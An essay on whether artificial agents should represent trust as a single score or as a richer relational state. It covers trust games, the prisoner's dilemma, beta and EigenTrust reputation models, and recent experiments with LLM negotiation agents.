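# Trust between agents as a state of a relationship: whether a system can represent, learn, repair and keep it

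## What trust is, and what a relational state would be

Trust is the stance of a party that relies on another to do something without being sure that the other will do it. Philosophers have mostly studied trust between people, economists have measured it in laboratory experiments with money, and computer scientists took it up once software agents began delegating work to one another. Most artificial agents that model trust store it as one score per partner, which rises when the partner delivers and falls when it does not. The alternative is to represent trust as a state of the relationship that includes who relies on whom, for what, their history, and what is still owed. Whether a system could form, use and keep such a state depends partly on what "trust" means, since people use the word for several different things.

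Suppose agent A pays the suppliers of a small firm and delegates the checking of invoices to agent B. B compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, and A pays whatever B approves. A is the trustor, the party that makes itself vulnerable by trusting, and B is the trustee, the party that A trusts. A is vulnerable because if B approves a forged invoice, the firm loses the money and A finds out too late to get it back.

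A could lower that risk by rechecking some of B's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, such monitoring reduces trust, at least past some threshold, because a trustor has to leave the trustee some discretion. If A rechecks every invoice, B's approval no longer decides anything. Some precautions don't reduce trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance but still trusts the teenager. A could likewise insure the firm against fraud and still trust B.

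Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will happen, with no attitude toward whoever brings it about. A relies on the server clock to date its payments correctly and plans around that, perhaps with some doubts. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. They more widely accept that the trustee must be both competent and willing. For example, B must be able to spot a forgery and motivated to look for one. B may be a program, but that does not obviously prevent A from trusting it. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that one can trust artificial agents but only rely on machinery.

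Trust also usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", so A may trust B to check invoices but not to negotiate with suppliers. This relation has three places (A, B and X), and Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, adds a fourth for the goal that makes X worth doing. B's checking might be good enough for catching fraud but too loose for a tax audit. Most philosophers take the task-specific form as basic and build general trust ("A trusts B") out of it, although a minority object that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind. If the majority is right, an agent that keeps one number per partner, rather than one for each task, simplifies a relation with three or four places.

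Trustworthiness is the trustee's property of deserving trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Suppose A trusts B because B has checked 200 invoices without an error, and then someone bribes B's operator. A's trust is still justified because its evidence has not changed, but B is no longer trustworthy. A cannot detect this change from the evidence it has stored, however detailed the record.

Reputation is what third parties report or believe about a trustee, and a trustor can use it as evidence. If A has never worked with B, it can ask a third agent, C, which has. C can report how B treated C, but B may treat A differently. Distrust is more than the absence of trust. A does not distrust B if it simply has no view of B as a negotiator, or if it keeps a job from B only because B is overloaded.

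### Two games that isolate trust

Delegated work is messy to study, so much of the research uses two small games. The first, the trust game, comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two strangers in separate rooms each start with $10. The sender, who is the trustor, passes any part of their $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The receiver then decides how much to send back, and the game ends. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing. Both go home with $10, although sending the full $10 would have given the pair $40 to divide.

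The pairs played once, and neither the players nor the experimenter knew who had made which decision. This removed the ordinary reasons for behaving well: a reputation to protect in later rounds, a contract, and the threat of punishment.

Of the 32 senders, 30 sent something. *Gender and Culture* (Croson and Buchan, 1999) gives the averages as $5.16 sent and $4.66 returned. Individual choices varied widely, according to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an EconPort teaching page on the experiment. Five senders passed the whole $10, six passed exactly half, and two passed $1. Of the 28 receivers whose senders had passed more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the sender had passed. A sender breaks even when a third of the tripled money comes back. On average about 30% came back, so senders lost slightly.

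Berg and her co-authors then ran the game with 28 new pairs and showed everyone a summary of the earlier 32 decisions, which they called social history. The average sum sent hardly moved, to $5.36, but the average return rose to $6.46, so senders went from a typical loss of 50 cents to a gain of $1.10. The rise in returns is weak evidence by itself because it reaches only the 10% significance level, but the tighter link between the amounts sent and returned was significant. The summary described how other people had behaved in the same roles and contained nothing about the partner in the other room. Pairs had no past or future together in either version, so any trust the game measures is trust outside a relationship.

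What does the sum sent measure, then? Confusion about the rules is not a very promising explanation. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, changed how they presented the game and used a questionnaire to prompt players to think strategically, and to their surprise none of the changes lowered the sums. A pure bet on the receiver's behaviour does not fit well either. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that trustors lost money on average in 1995 and in many replications, so if trust were only an investment, people would keep making bad ones. (Someone who plays once never gets to learn from the loss, which softens the point a little.)

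Expectation is still part of trust. Croson and Buchan ran the game with 186 students in China, Japan, Korea and the United States, in sessions that also varied how far players could communicate. Senders who expected more back sent more. Receivers returned a larger proportion when the sender had passed more, which suggests that they were responding to the sender's act rather than following a fixed habit of generosity. Although the players were strangers who would never meet, 57% of the women and 24% of the men among the receivers said they felt "extremely obligated" to return at least what the sender had sent.

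The prisoner's dilemma makes each player trustor and trustee at once. Both choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The conventional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for your partner |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for your partner | 1 each |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Steady cooperation, at 3 a round, is also better than taking turns to exploit each other, which averages 2.5.

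When the game is repeated, a move can reward or punish what the partner did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a known last round from games that might always continue. He also described a strategy now called Grim, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever.

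Whether Grim sustains cooperation depends on w, the probability that another round follows the present one. Two Grim players who keep cooperating can each expect 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − w). A player who defects against Grim gets 5 now and at most 1 in every later round, for an expected total of at most 5 + w/(1 − w). The two totals are equal at w = 1/2, so with these payoffs cooperation holds only if there is at least an even chance of playing again. Game theorists call the total a player expects from here on the continuation value of the relationship. It can account for all the cooperation in the iterated dilemma, whereas senders in the trust game sent half their money even when it was zero.

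### Scalars, states and sufficient states

A scalar is a single number, here usually between 0 and 1, where higher means more trust. A number whose digits encoded B's entire history would be a record rather than a scalar in this sense, because a higher number would not mean more trust in B.

A state is whatever an agent stores about the past and uses from now on. A trust score is therefore a small state, and a small state can be enough. The strategy Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects, needs only one bit to record whether the partner has ever defected. Even after 500 rounds, that bit determines Grim's next move, and the bit and the partner's next move together determine the bit's next value, so Grim needs no other details of those rounds.

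A state is sufficient if it summarises the past without losing anything needed to choose the next action or make the next update. The second requirement is easier to overlook. Suppose B has got 9 invoices right out of 10, and another checker, D, has got 900 right out of 1,000. Both score 0.9. If each now makes one more mistake, B's success rate drops to 0.82 and D's barely moves. An agent could calculate these new rates if it had stored two counts for each checker, but not if it had stored only the 0.9. The two counts are sufficient provided that nothing else about the history matters, such as which invoices went wrong, in what order, and what B did about it afterwards.

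A relational state drops that proviso. It is a stored description of a particular pair, covering the direction of reliance, the domains, the history, the open commitments, and what each expects of the other. For example, it might record that A relies on B to check invoices, while B relies on A only for prompt delivery notes. It might also record that B has checked 200 invoices and made one serious mistake, on a bill in a foreign currency. B then promised to recheck every foreign-currency bill by the end of the month and has not yet finished. That promise is a commitment, an obligation from one party to another that can be open, fulfilled, broken or released.

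None of this shows that A needs the longer description. An entry is worth keeping only if it would change how A acts or updates. If A would send B the same invoices whether or not the recheck was outstanding, and would interpret B's next slip the same way, then A doesn't need to record the commitment, and two counts are enough. The disagreement between scalar and relational accounts is largely about how often this is true of real partnerships.

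### Three questions and three answers

Discussions of trust in artificial agents often conflate three separate questions: whether an agent can store trust as a number, whether it can learn trust from experience, and whether it can have maximising trust as its goal. An engineer can enter a table of trust scores by hand, so that the agent stores trust without learning it. A program trained on thousands of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma may learn when to cooperate without containing anything an observer could identify as a trust score. An agent that stores and learns trust very well could still do badly with trust as its goal, since the easiest way to increase its trust in another agent may be to stop looking at that agent's mistakes. It also matters whether a designer is concerned with the agent that trusts (the trustor) or the agent that is trusted (the trustee). Chen discusses building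 a reward function (the signal that a learning agent tries to maximise) so that agents respond well to being trusted. This sets a target for the trustee's conduct but leaves open what the trustor should store.

The main dispute is over storage, and it has three answers.

- A number is enough, because trusting B comes down to judging it likely enough that B will do the job.
- A structured record is needed, because two partners can earn the same number and still call for different treatment, depending on what happened and what remains owed.
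- Trust is an attitude that no record captures, because it involves holding the trustee to something, and because people sometimes keep trusting a friend against the evidence.

The numerical answer can account for much of what seems to call for a richer record, because the threshold for trust can change with the stakes. In Chen's version, 1 stands for complete trust, 0 for complete distrust and 0.5 for uncertainty, and A trusts B when the probability m that A assigns to B's doing the job is at least some threshold n. Suppose that a wrongly approved invoice costs the firm $100 and that A can recheck any invoice perfectly for $2. A does better to leave B's work alone when (1 − m) × 100 is less than 2, that is, when m is above 0.98. For a $1,000 invoice, m must be above 0.998. If m is 0.99, A should therefore accept the $100 invoice without rechecking it and recheck the $1,000 one. A needs only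 one stored number and the size of the invoice to make each decision, though an onlooker might think A had two different attitudes to B.

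## Trust as a single number

Reductionists about trust hold that every decision to trust works like A's choice of which invoices to recheck. For them, trusting B means having a high enough expectation of what B will do, so an agent need store only one number for each partner, or one for each partner and task. The sociologist Diego Gambetta stated this view in 1988, describing trust as "a particular level of subjective probability" that another agent will perform a particular action. The probability is subjective because it measures the trustor's own degree of belief, so two trustors with different evidence can reasonably give B different numbers. Gambetta added that calling someone trustworthy implies that this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them (quoted in Cohen 2014, *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*).

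How much trust is enough depends on the stakes. In his 1981–82 lecture *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his repaired ship until it received £200,000, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The bank's manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract or any other paperwork.

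According to Coleman, only three quantities matter to the manager: the chance p that the shipowner will repay, the loss L if he does not, and the gain G if he does. A manager who neither seeks nor avoids risk should lend when the expected gain, pG, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)L. This rearranges to

p/(1 − p) > L/G

The left side is the odds that the trustee will prove trustworthy. For Hambros, L was £200,000, while G was the shipowner's future business, which is harder to value. If that business were worth £10,000, L/G would be 20 and the manager should lend only if p were above 20/21, or about 0.95. For the $100 invoice, the rule gives the same threshold as before, 0.98.

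This gives reductionists a good reply to anyone who wants a longer record. If B's unfinished recheck of foreign-currency bills matters to A, that is presumably because B is less likely to get those bills right or because a mistake on them would cost more, and A can adjust p or L accordingly. A fact about B that changes none of the three quantities cannot change the decision. Coleman gives a similar explanation for why bankers put effort into gathering information. It moves their estimate of p away from the point of indifference, so they can be more certain that their decision is correct.

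The definition also covers people who calculate less. Cohen points out that a banker who had no financial information and lent on instinct would still fit it, because it concerns what the banker expects, not how he came to expect it. Evidence that trust often has emotional causes therefore does not count against the definition.

### Whether a calculated bet is trust at all

Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, discussed the Hambros loan from a later book by Coleman. Williamson, an economist, accepted that the manager had made a calculation but thought that this left nothing for the word "trust" to explain. In Cohen's reconstruction, Hambros lent the money because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of future business from him. Adding that the manager trusted the shipowner is then redundant, and may mislead by suggesting that something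 other than calculation was at work.

Williamson went on to call calculative trust "a contradiction in terms". He reserved trust for personal relationships, in which people do not monitor each other, are inclined to forgive, and treat the relationship as a whole instead of judging it deal by deal. His argument supports the reductionist only about commerce. It implies that an agent paying a firm's suppliers needs only an estimate of risk, but also that this estimate is not trust. An engineer could accept both claims by renaming the trust score a risk score, without changing the program. Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, goes further, holding that trust is inescapably calculative, which seems to leave no exception for friends and family.

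Cohen replies that Williamson confuses what trust is with why someone trusts. The manager might calculate that relying on the shipowner's word is worth the risk and then rely on it, which would be trust with a calculated motive. Cohen concedes that an onlooker would see the same loan whether the manager was trusting or betting, since the difference lies in the manager's psychology. For a software agent, I don't know where else to look for this difference except in what the agent stores and how it acts.

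Another reply, *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, bases its argument on the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Under uncertainty, a trustor can calculate carefully and still be open to betrayal. Gambetta's definition can partly accommodate this, because a trustor can hold a degree of belief without knowing the true odds. But the number may then depend heavily on the trustor's starting assumptions, which the algorithms below have to make explicit.

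### Computing the number from experience

Coleman's rule takes p as given, but a software agent needs a way to obtain it. Stephen Marsh made an early attempt to formalise trust for computers in his 1994 doctoral thesis. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) describes his model as a subjective expectation that depends on competence, willingness and perceived risk. In eCampusOntario's *Can We See It?*, Marsh recalls that he wanted a form of trust that computers could use, and that work on subjective probability drew him to numbers. But he doubts that trust is really a probability.

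Most later algorithms take the old score and the partner's latest act and compute a new score, a general form that Nojoumian (2017) sets out in *Rational Trust Modeling*. The simplest is the exponential moving average:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the partner cooperated and 0 if it did not, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest outcome counts. With α at 0.3, one act of cooperation raises a partner's score from 0.5 to 0.65. The agent stores only the score, and the influence of each past act shrinks by the same proportion at every update.

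The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, keeps two counts instead: s successes and f failures. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before any evidence arrives it treats every possible success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then turns the counts into a bell-like or lopsided curve over possible success rates, called a beta distribution, and the trust score is the mean of that curve:

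trust = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

Suppose B has promised ten times to return a batch of invoices by Friday, and has kept eight of the promises and broken two. B's score is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. By the same formula, a stranger scores 1/2. Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define trust this way, as the expected probability that an agent will keep a promise, with a separate value for each type of promise. The 0.75 therefore applies to B's punctuality, and B's skill at spotting forgeries needs its own counts. Keeping separate values partly answers the complaint that one number per partner ignores the task.

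To apply Coleman's rule to the 0.75, suppose A gets a $50 discount if B returns the next batch on time and pays a $120 late fee if B does not. A could instead use a slower service that brings neither. The odds that B keeps its promise are 0.75/0.25 = 3, and L/G is 120/50 = 2.4, so A should rely on B, with an expected gain of $7.50. If the late fee were $180, L/G would be 3.6 and A should use the slower service.

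B's raw success rate, however, is 0.8, which gives odds of 4. An agent using the raw rate would rely on B even with the $180 fee, so the prior determines the decision here, although it contains no evidence about B. The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After 80 kept promises and 20 broken ones, the score is 0.79, the odds are about 3.9, and A should accept the job. Bergstra and Burgess acknowledge the difficulty. They think that agents normally have too little evidence to estimate reliability properly, and that any such estimate depends on somewhat ad hoc choices.

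The plain beta score ignores the order of events. If B's underlying reliability never changes, that is correct, because the order contains no information. If B can deteriorate or improve, recent promises should count for more. A forgetting factor deals with this by multiplying the old counts by a number below 1 before adding each new result. The ten promises then give different scores depending on which came first:

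| Update rule | 8 kept, then 2 broken | 2 broken, then 8 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, α = 0.3, starting at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Beta, no forgetting | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Beta, forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Forgetting also limits how much trust B can earn. With a factor of 0.9 and one promise per update, the discounted count of kept promises never exceeds 10, so the score never exceeds 11/12, or about 0.92, however long B goes without a lapse. An agent that applied this rule to $100 invoices, which require a score of 0.98, would never stop rechecking them. The designer can raise the factor, but the agent will then be slower to notice if B gets worse.

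### Using other agents' reports

In one of Coleman's examples of trust through a third party, a farmer's hay baler broke when rain was coming, and a stranger baled the hay because a neighbour they both knew had asked. Coleman calls the neighbour an adviser. An adviser who turns out to be wrong loses credibility, whereas a guarantor loses money. Hambros was a guarantor for the Amsterdam bank that paid the shipyard.

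TRAVOS, a 2006 model by Luke Teacy and colleagues, combines the trustor's direct experience with witnesses' reports and discounts reports from unreliable sources. In the simplified version that Babashov and Gini use, the trustor averages the reports, weighting each by the witness's credibility, and then mixes this average with its own beta score. The reports get more weight when the trustor has little experience of its own.

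Suppose A's own score for B is 0.75. Agent C, with a credibility of 0.9, reports 0.3, and agent E, with a credibility of 0.3, reports 0.9. The weighted average of the reports is (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45. If A gives the reports a weight of 0.2, its final score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.69. The odds fall from 3 to about 2.2, below the 2.4 required for the job with the $120 late fee. A therefore doesn't give B that job, although it would have done so on its own evidence alone.

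Witnesses can lie. Nojoumian lists seven attacks on trust scores, including "bad-mouthing", in which colluders submit negative reviews of outsiders, and "ballot-stuffing", in which they fake transactions with one another to raise their own scores. In a third attack, a seller cheats its customers and then returns under a new name. To counter this, Nojoumian adds the seller's time in the market to the update, so that an established seller gains more trust from a good sale than a newcomer does. A seller who changes its name loses this advantage. Designers can therefore block at least some attacks by changing the inputs to a single score. This is harder when an attack exploits what a single score leaves out, as when a seller is honest in cheap deals and cheats in expensive ones.

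EigenTrust uses witnesses much more extensively and gives each agent one score for the whole network. Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published it in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some files are fake or malicious. For every other peer, each peer subtracts the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones, sets negative results to zero, and scales the results to add up to 1. It then weights the opinions of other peers by its trust in them, does the same with the opinions of those peers' contacts, and so on. If chains of trust connect all the peers and the calculation does not cycle, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, which is the left principal eigenvector of the matrix of scaled opinions.

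For example, in a network of three peers, suppose A gives B 0.8 and C 0.2, while B and C each divide their trust equally between the other two. The network's scores settle at 0.33 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.27 for C. From its own experience, A trusted B four times as much as C, but B's network score is only 1.5 times C's.

B's 0.40 is a share of the network's trust, not the probability that B's next file is genuine, so A cannot use it in Coleman's rule. In a network of 1,000 peers, the average score would be 0.001 even if every peer were honest. EigenTrust can therefore help A choose which peer to download from, but not whether downloading from any of them is worth the risk. Bergstra and Burgess use a similar eigenvector calculation for what they call community trust, which they keep separate from one agent's trust in another.

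### Accurate scores and unused scores

In 2026 two groups tested scores of this kind in repeated games. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues built TASMAN, a negotiation game for agents that run on large language models. Five parties negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, each with four options. Each party has private preferences and a minimum it will accept, and a deal passes if four of the five support it. One party secretly wants no deal and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. The others are either "general" agents, who readily accept a satisfactory deal, or "hard bargainers", who hold out for more. A game lasts at most 15 rounds, and the same parties play 20 games over different projects.

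After every game, each agent updates a trust score for each of the other four. It carries only these four scores into the next game, since it cannot see the old transcripts. The experiment compared three ways of producing the scores. In the first, the model reports good and bad acts, and a beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 computes the scores. In the second, the model scores its partners on five fixed measures of obstruction and cooperation. In the third, it chooses its own criteria.

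In the games with two hard bargainers, honest agents scored the saboteur below every other party in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth game. The best method depended on the model, but only the beta formula stayed above 89% in every condition. It also did about as well as the more flexible methods on agreement and on the honest parties' gains, with no significant difference in 15 of 16 comparisons. But its scores are less useful as probabilities. Honest parties ended up at 0.75–0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a complete stranger's 0.5. The saboteur's score stayed that high because the agents reported much less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by the others.

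Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself produce more deals. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents trust scores without instructions on how to use them, agreement did not rise significantly in any condition. With instructions, the results depended on the model. Grok-4.1-Fast's agreement rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than without trust scores, rising from 45.5% to 68.5% in the games with one hard bargainer. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate rose by at most 16 points in those games and did not change significantly in the games with two hard bargainers, although Gemini had formed the more accurate scores.

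The instructions alone do not explain the gains. Instructed agents did worse with scores fixed at 0.5 than with updated scores in all twelve comparisons, and random scores produced no significant change from having no scores. To separate the quality of the scores from their use, the researchers took the scores that Grok had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents with instructions. In the games with one hard bargainer, the agreement rate with scores from the beta formula was 35.5% without instructions and 66% when instructed agents used the same scores.

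Sarker and colleagues call the shortfall the trust-agreement gap. It is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instructions for using them, minus the rate it does reach. Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the replay gives only a lower bound, here 30.5 points. In Coleman's terms, the agents had a usable estimate of p but no good rule for acting on it.

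In many of the failed games, an honest party proposed a deal that every honest party could have accepted, but one hard bargainer rejected it together with the saboteur. That hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. The design may have contributed to this, because a proposer received its trust scores for all the others, but a voter received only its score for the current proposer. A voter considering an honest party's proposal was therefore not reminded of its distrust of the saboteur.

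These results give some support to storing trust as a number. Four numbers were enough to raise agreement substantially without any transcript of earlier games, and the larger obstacle was how agents used them. But no condition let agents keep a fuller record, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have done better. The gains also came from models that, without trust scores, failed to agree in more than half of their games. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini already agreed in over 94% of games without the scores, so they had little room to improve.

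### A tournament with altered payoffs

Babashov and Gini compared trust models in a repeated two-player game. Their learning agents played 25-round matches against each of 47 strategies, repeating every match with five random seeds. The strategies included simple ones that copy the partner's last move and deceptive ones that cooperate for a while and then exploit the partner. One agent used a moving average of direct experience, another used the TRAVOS-like mixture, and a third used only witness reports ("hearsay"). A fourth estimated which type of player it was facing and converted that belief into a single probability of cooperation. A fifth, "adversarial" variant involved falsified reports.

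The paper calls its game an iterated prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs make each round a game of Chicken. The payoffs of 5, 3 and 0 are the conventional ones for a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection gives each player −1 instead of 1. Since −1 is worse than the 0 a player gets for cooperating when the other defects, the best reply to defection is to cooperate. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves.

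The change alters how an agent should act on a trust score. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. In a single round, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1. Cooperating is better when p is below 1/3, so a player who cares only about that round should cooperate with partners it distrusts and defect against those it trusts. Repetition complicates this, because partners may retaliate. But against a strategy that always defects, an agent that correctly expects defection and defects too scores −25 over a match, while one that always cooperates scores 0. With the conventional payoffs, the first agent would score 25 and the second would still score 0.

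The TRAVOS-like and hearsay agents had the highest average score per match, 63.3, followed by direct experience at 61.4, the agent that estimated types at 53.6 and the adversarial variant at 45.2. Two agents that cooperate in all 25 rounds earn 75 each. After correction for multiple comparisons, the adversarial variant scored significantly lower than the top three. The four honest models did not differ significantly from one another, so the tournament gives little reason to prefer one way of computing the number over another.

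The hearsay agent and the TRAVOS-like agent tie at the top, with identical averages against every class of opponent and identical variation across opponents. This is odd because the hearsay agent ignores its own experience and the TRAVOS-like agent does not. Perhaps the difference between their trust scores rarely or never changed a move. Babashov and Gini acknowledge that they have not yet run the same learning agents without trust scores, so the tournament cannot show that any of the scores helped.

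## What a single number leaves out

B kept eight promises and broke two, which gave it a beta score of 0.75. A newcomer that has made two promises and kept both also scores (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. If each of them now breaks a promise, the newcomer's score falls to 3/5, or 0.60, and B's only to 9/13, or 0.69. An agent that had stored only the 0.75 could not calculate the new score.

This example fails a test that follows from the definition of a sufficient state. A trust score is sufficient only if any two histories that produce the same score warrant the same action now and the same update after whatever happens next. One pair that breaks either condition shows that the score is not sufficient.

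A may also need to treat the newcomer and B differently. Suppose the late fee is $180, so that under Coleman's rule A should rely on a partner only if its score is above 0.783, and A has four batches to assign one after another. Giving the first batch to either partner, at a score of 0.75, loses A $7.50 on average. But if the newcomer returns it on time, the newcomer's score rises to 0.80, and each of the other three batches is then worth $4 on average. The chance of that is 75%, so the expected gain from trying the newcomer is at least 0.75 × $12 − $7.50 = $1.50. B's score would rise only to 0.77 after one more kept promise, which is still too low, and four batches are too few for A to recover the cost of trying B. A should therefore try the newcomer but not B.

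A can fix this easily by storing two counts, or by storing the number of promises alongside the score. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World*, likewise observe that ten interactions make a trustor more certain than one does. They add that any numerical measure of trust will miss some of the variables that influence it, though not every omission would make a score fail the test.

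### Domains and causes

Suppose B and D have each checked 100 invoices and got 90 right. B got all 80 domestic invoices right but only 10 of the 20 in foreign currencies, while D got 72 of the domestic invoices and 18 of the foreign-currency ones right. Both have an overall beta score of 0.89. On foreign-currency invoices alone, B's score is 0.50 and D's is 0.86, so A should send those to D and the domestic ones to B.

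Separate scores for separate tasks solve this if the designer knows in advance which tasks to separate, but each score then rests on less evidence. If A is considering B for B's first tax return, a separate score for tax returns would be 0.5, the same as a stranger's, whereas the overall score would be 0.89. Neither is obviously right, because how much B's record with invoices should count towards tax returns depends on why B got some invoices right and others wrong.

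The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman offered a standard way of sorting such reasons in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They distinguished three grounds for judging a trustee trustworthy:

- Ability is the trustee's skill in the domain in question.
- Benevolence is the trustee's goodwill towards this particular trustor, apart from any profit it expects.
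- Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

Suppose three checkers have each handled eight invoices properly and two badly. The first cannot read scanned documents (a lack of ability). The second put A's work aside whenever a friendlier client called (a lack of benevolence towards A). The third approved two forgeries in return for a bribe (a lack of integrity). All three score 0.75, but A should respond to each differently. It should send the first only typed invoices and perhaps find a backup for the second. It should stop using the third and recheck the eight invoices that seemed to be in order. An update rule that only adds new results to old counts would not make A recheck those eight.

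A reductionist can again reply that the cause matters only through its effect on the probability of success. For the checker that can't read scans, that probability is near 1 on typed invoices and near 0 on scanned ones. But A has to work out the probability from what it has stored, and it can't do that from 0.75 alone. Gambetta's definition could therefore be correct about trust at the moment of decision, but an agent would still need to store more than one number to work out the probability.

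### Direction and chains of trust

Trust has a direction. Lim and colleagues point out that a trustee may trust the trustor less in return, or not at all, especially when one has authority over the other. Ordinary trust scores capture this because A stores a score for B and B stores its own score for A. But A does not usually store an estimate of how much B trusts A.

That estimate can matter for A's decisions. Suppose both of B's late batches came just after A had paid B late. B may have stopped expecting prompt payment and put A's work at the back of the queue. A could then make B more punctual by paying on time, but the score of 0.75 doesn't show this because it reflects only B's conduct. A would need a record of its own conduct alongside B's to see the pattern.

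Trust is also not transitive, so A should not necessarily trust C just because A trusts B and B trusts C. Suppose A gives B a score of 0.9 for checking invoices, and B gives C a score of 0.9 for translating them. The product, 0.81, is A's probability that C will do a job for A only under strong assumptions. A's score for B would have to measure how well B judges translators, but it measures how well B checks invoices. A would have to want a translation from C and not, say, a negotiation. C would also have to treat A as it treats B, but C may work hard for B only because B supplies most of its income. Even then, 0.81 would be right only if C always failed when B was wrong about it.

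Lim and colleagues list transitivity among the properties of digital trust, but say that how much trust carries over depends on the environment and the agents. EigenTrust relies heavily on transitivity, because it gives more weight to a peer's opinions of others if that peer has supplied good files. This is reasonable on a file-sharing network to the extent that peers treat all strangers alike and those that supply genuine files also report honestly. It is less reasonable where an agent's conduct depends on its relationship with the agent recommending it.

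### The order of events

Suppose a partner has made ten promises and broken two of them. The two failures might be next to each other, perhaps because of a single outage, or far apart. Plain counts give 0.75 in both cases. A forgetting factor makes the score depend on order, but not on whether the failures were adjacent:

| Promises broken | Plain beta score | With a forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
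| 5th and 6th (adjacent) | 0.75 | 0.736 |
| 3rd and 8th (spread) | 0.75 | 0.731 |
| 6th and 7th (adjacent) | 0.75 | 0.720 |

With forgetting, each later promise multiplies a failure's weight by 0.9. By the end, failures on the 5th and 6th promises have a combined weight of 0.59 + 0.66 = 1.25, compared with 0.48 + 0.81 = 1.29 for failures on the 3rd and 8th. The adjacent pair therefore lowers the score slightly less, but it would lower it slightly more if it came one promise later. Because the rule weights failures by how recent they are, an adjacent pair can produce a higher or lower score than a separated pair.

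If a partner's reliability never changes, the order of its failures doesn't matter, including whether they are adjacent. But some partners have good and bad spells, so that one failure makes another more likely. For such a partner, A could count what happened after each kept promise. When the failures were the 5th and 6th, a kept promise was followed by another six times out of seven, and the beta formula gives (6 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.78 as the probability that the next promise is kept. When they were the 3rd and 8th, the count was five out of seven, which gives 0.67. The job with the $50 discount and the $120 late fee requires a probability of at least 0.71, so A should accept it after the adjacent failures and decline it after the spread ones.

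Ten promises are very little evidence for a pattern of this kind, and an agent that looks for runs of kept or broken promises will sometimes find them in random outcomes. But the agent needs to store little extra, only the outcome of the latest promise and four counts, one for each possible pair of consecutive outcomes.

### Whether different measures of trust agree

Each of these losses shows that a score can leave out too much. Trust may also not be a single quantity. If it is, anything that raises trust should raise every good measure of it.

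Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, checked this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In each conversation the same model played both trustor and trustee. The researchers tried to build trust in 24 ways, which included short exchanges of small talk, prewritten friendly dialogues, and instructions telling the trustor that the two already had a relationship. They then measured the trustor's trust in three ways:

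- It answered an 18-item questionnaire, designed for people in close relationships, about the trustee's dependability and predictability and its own faith in the trustee.
- It decided how much to invest with the trustee in variants of the trust game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.
- It answered contested questions and compared politicians after the trustee had argued against its usual answer. The arguments were the same however the researchers had built trust.

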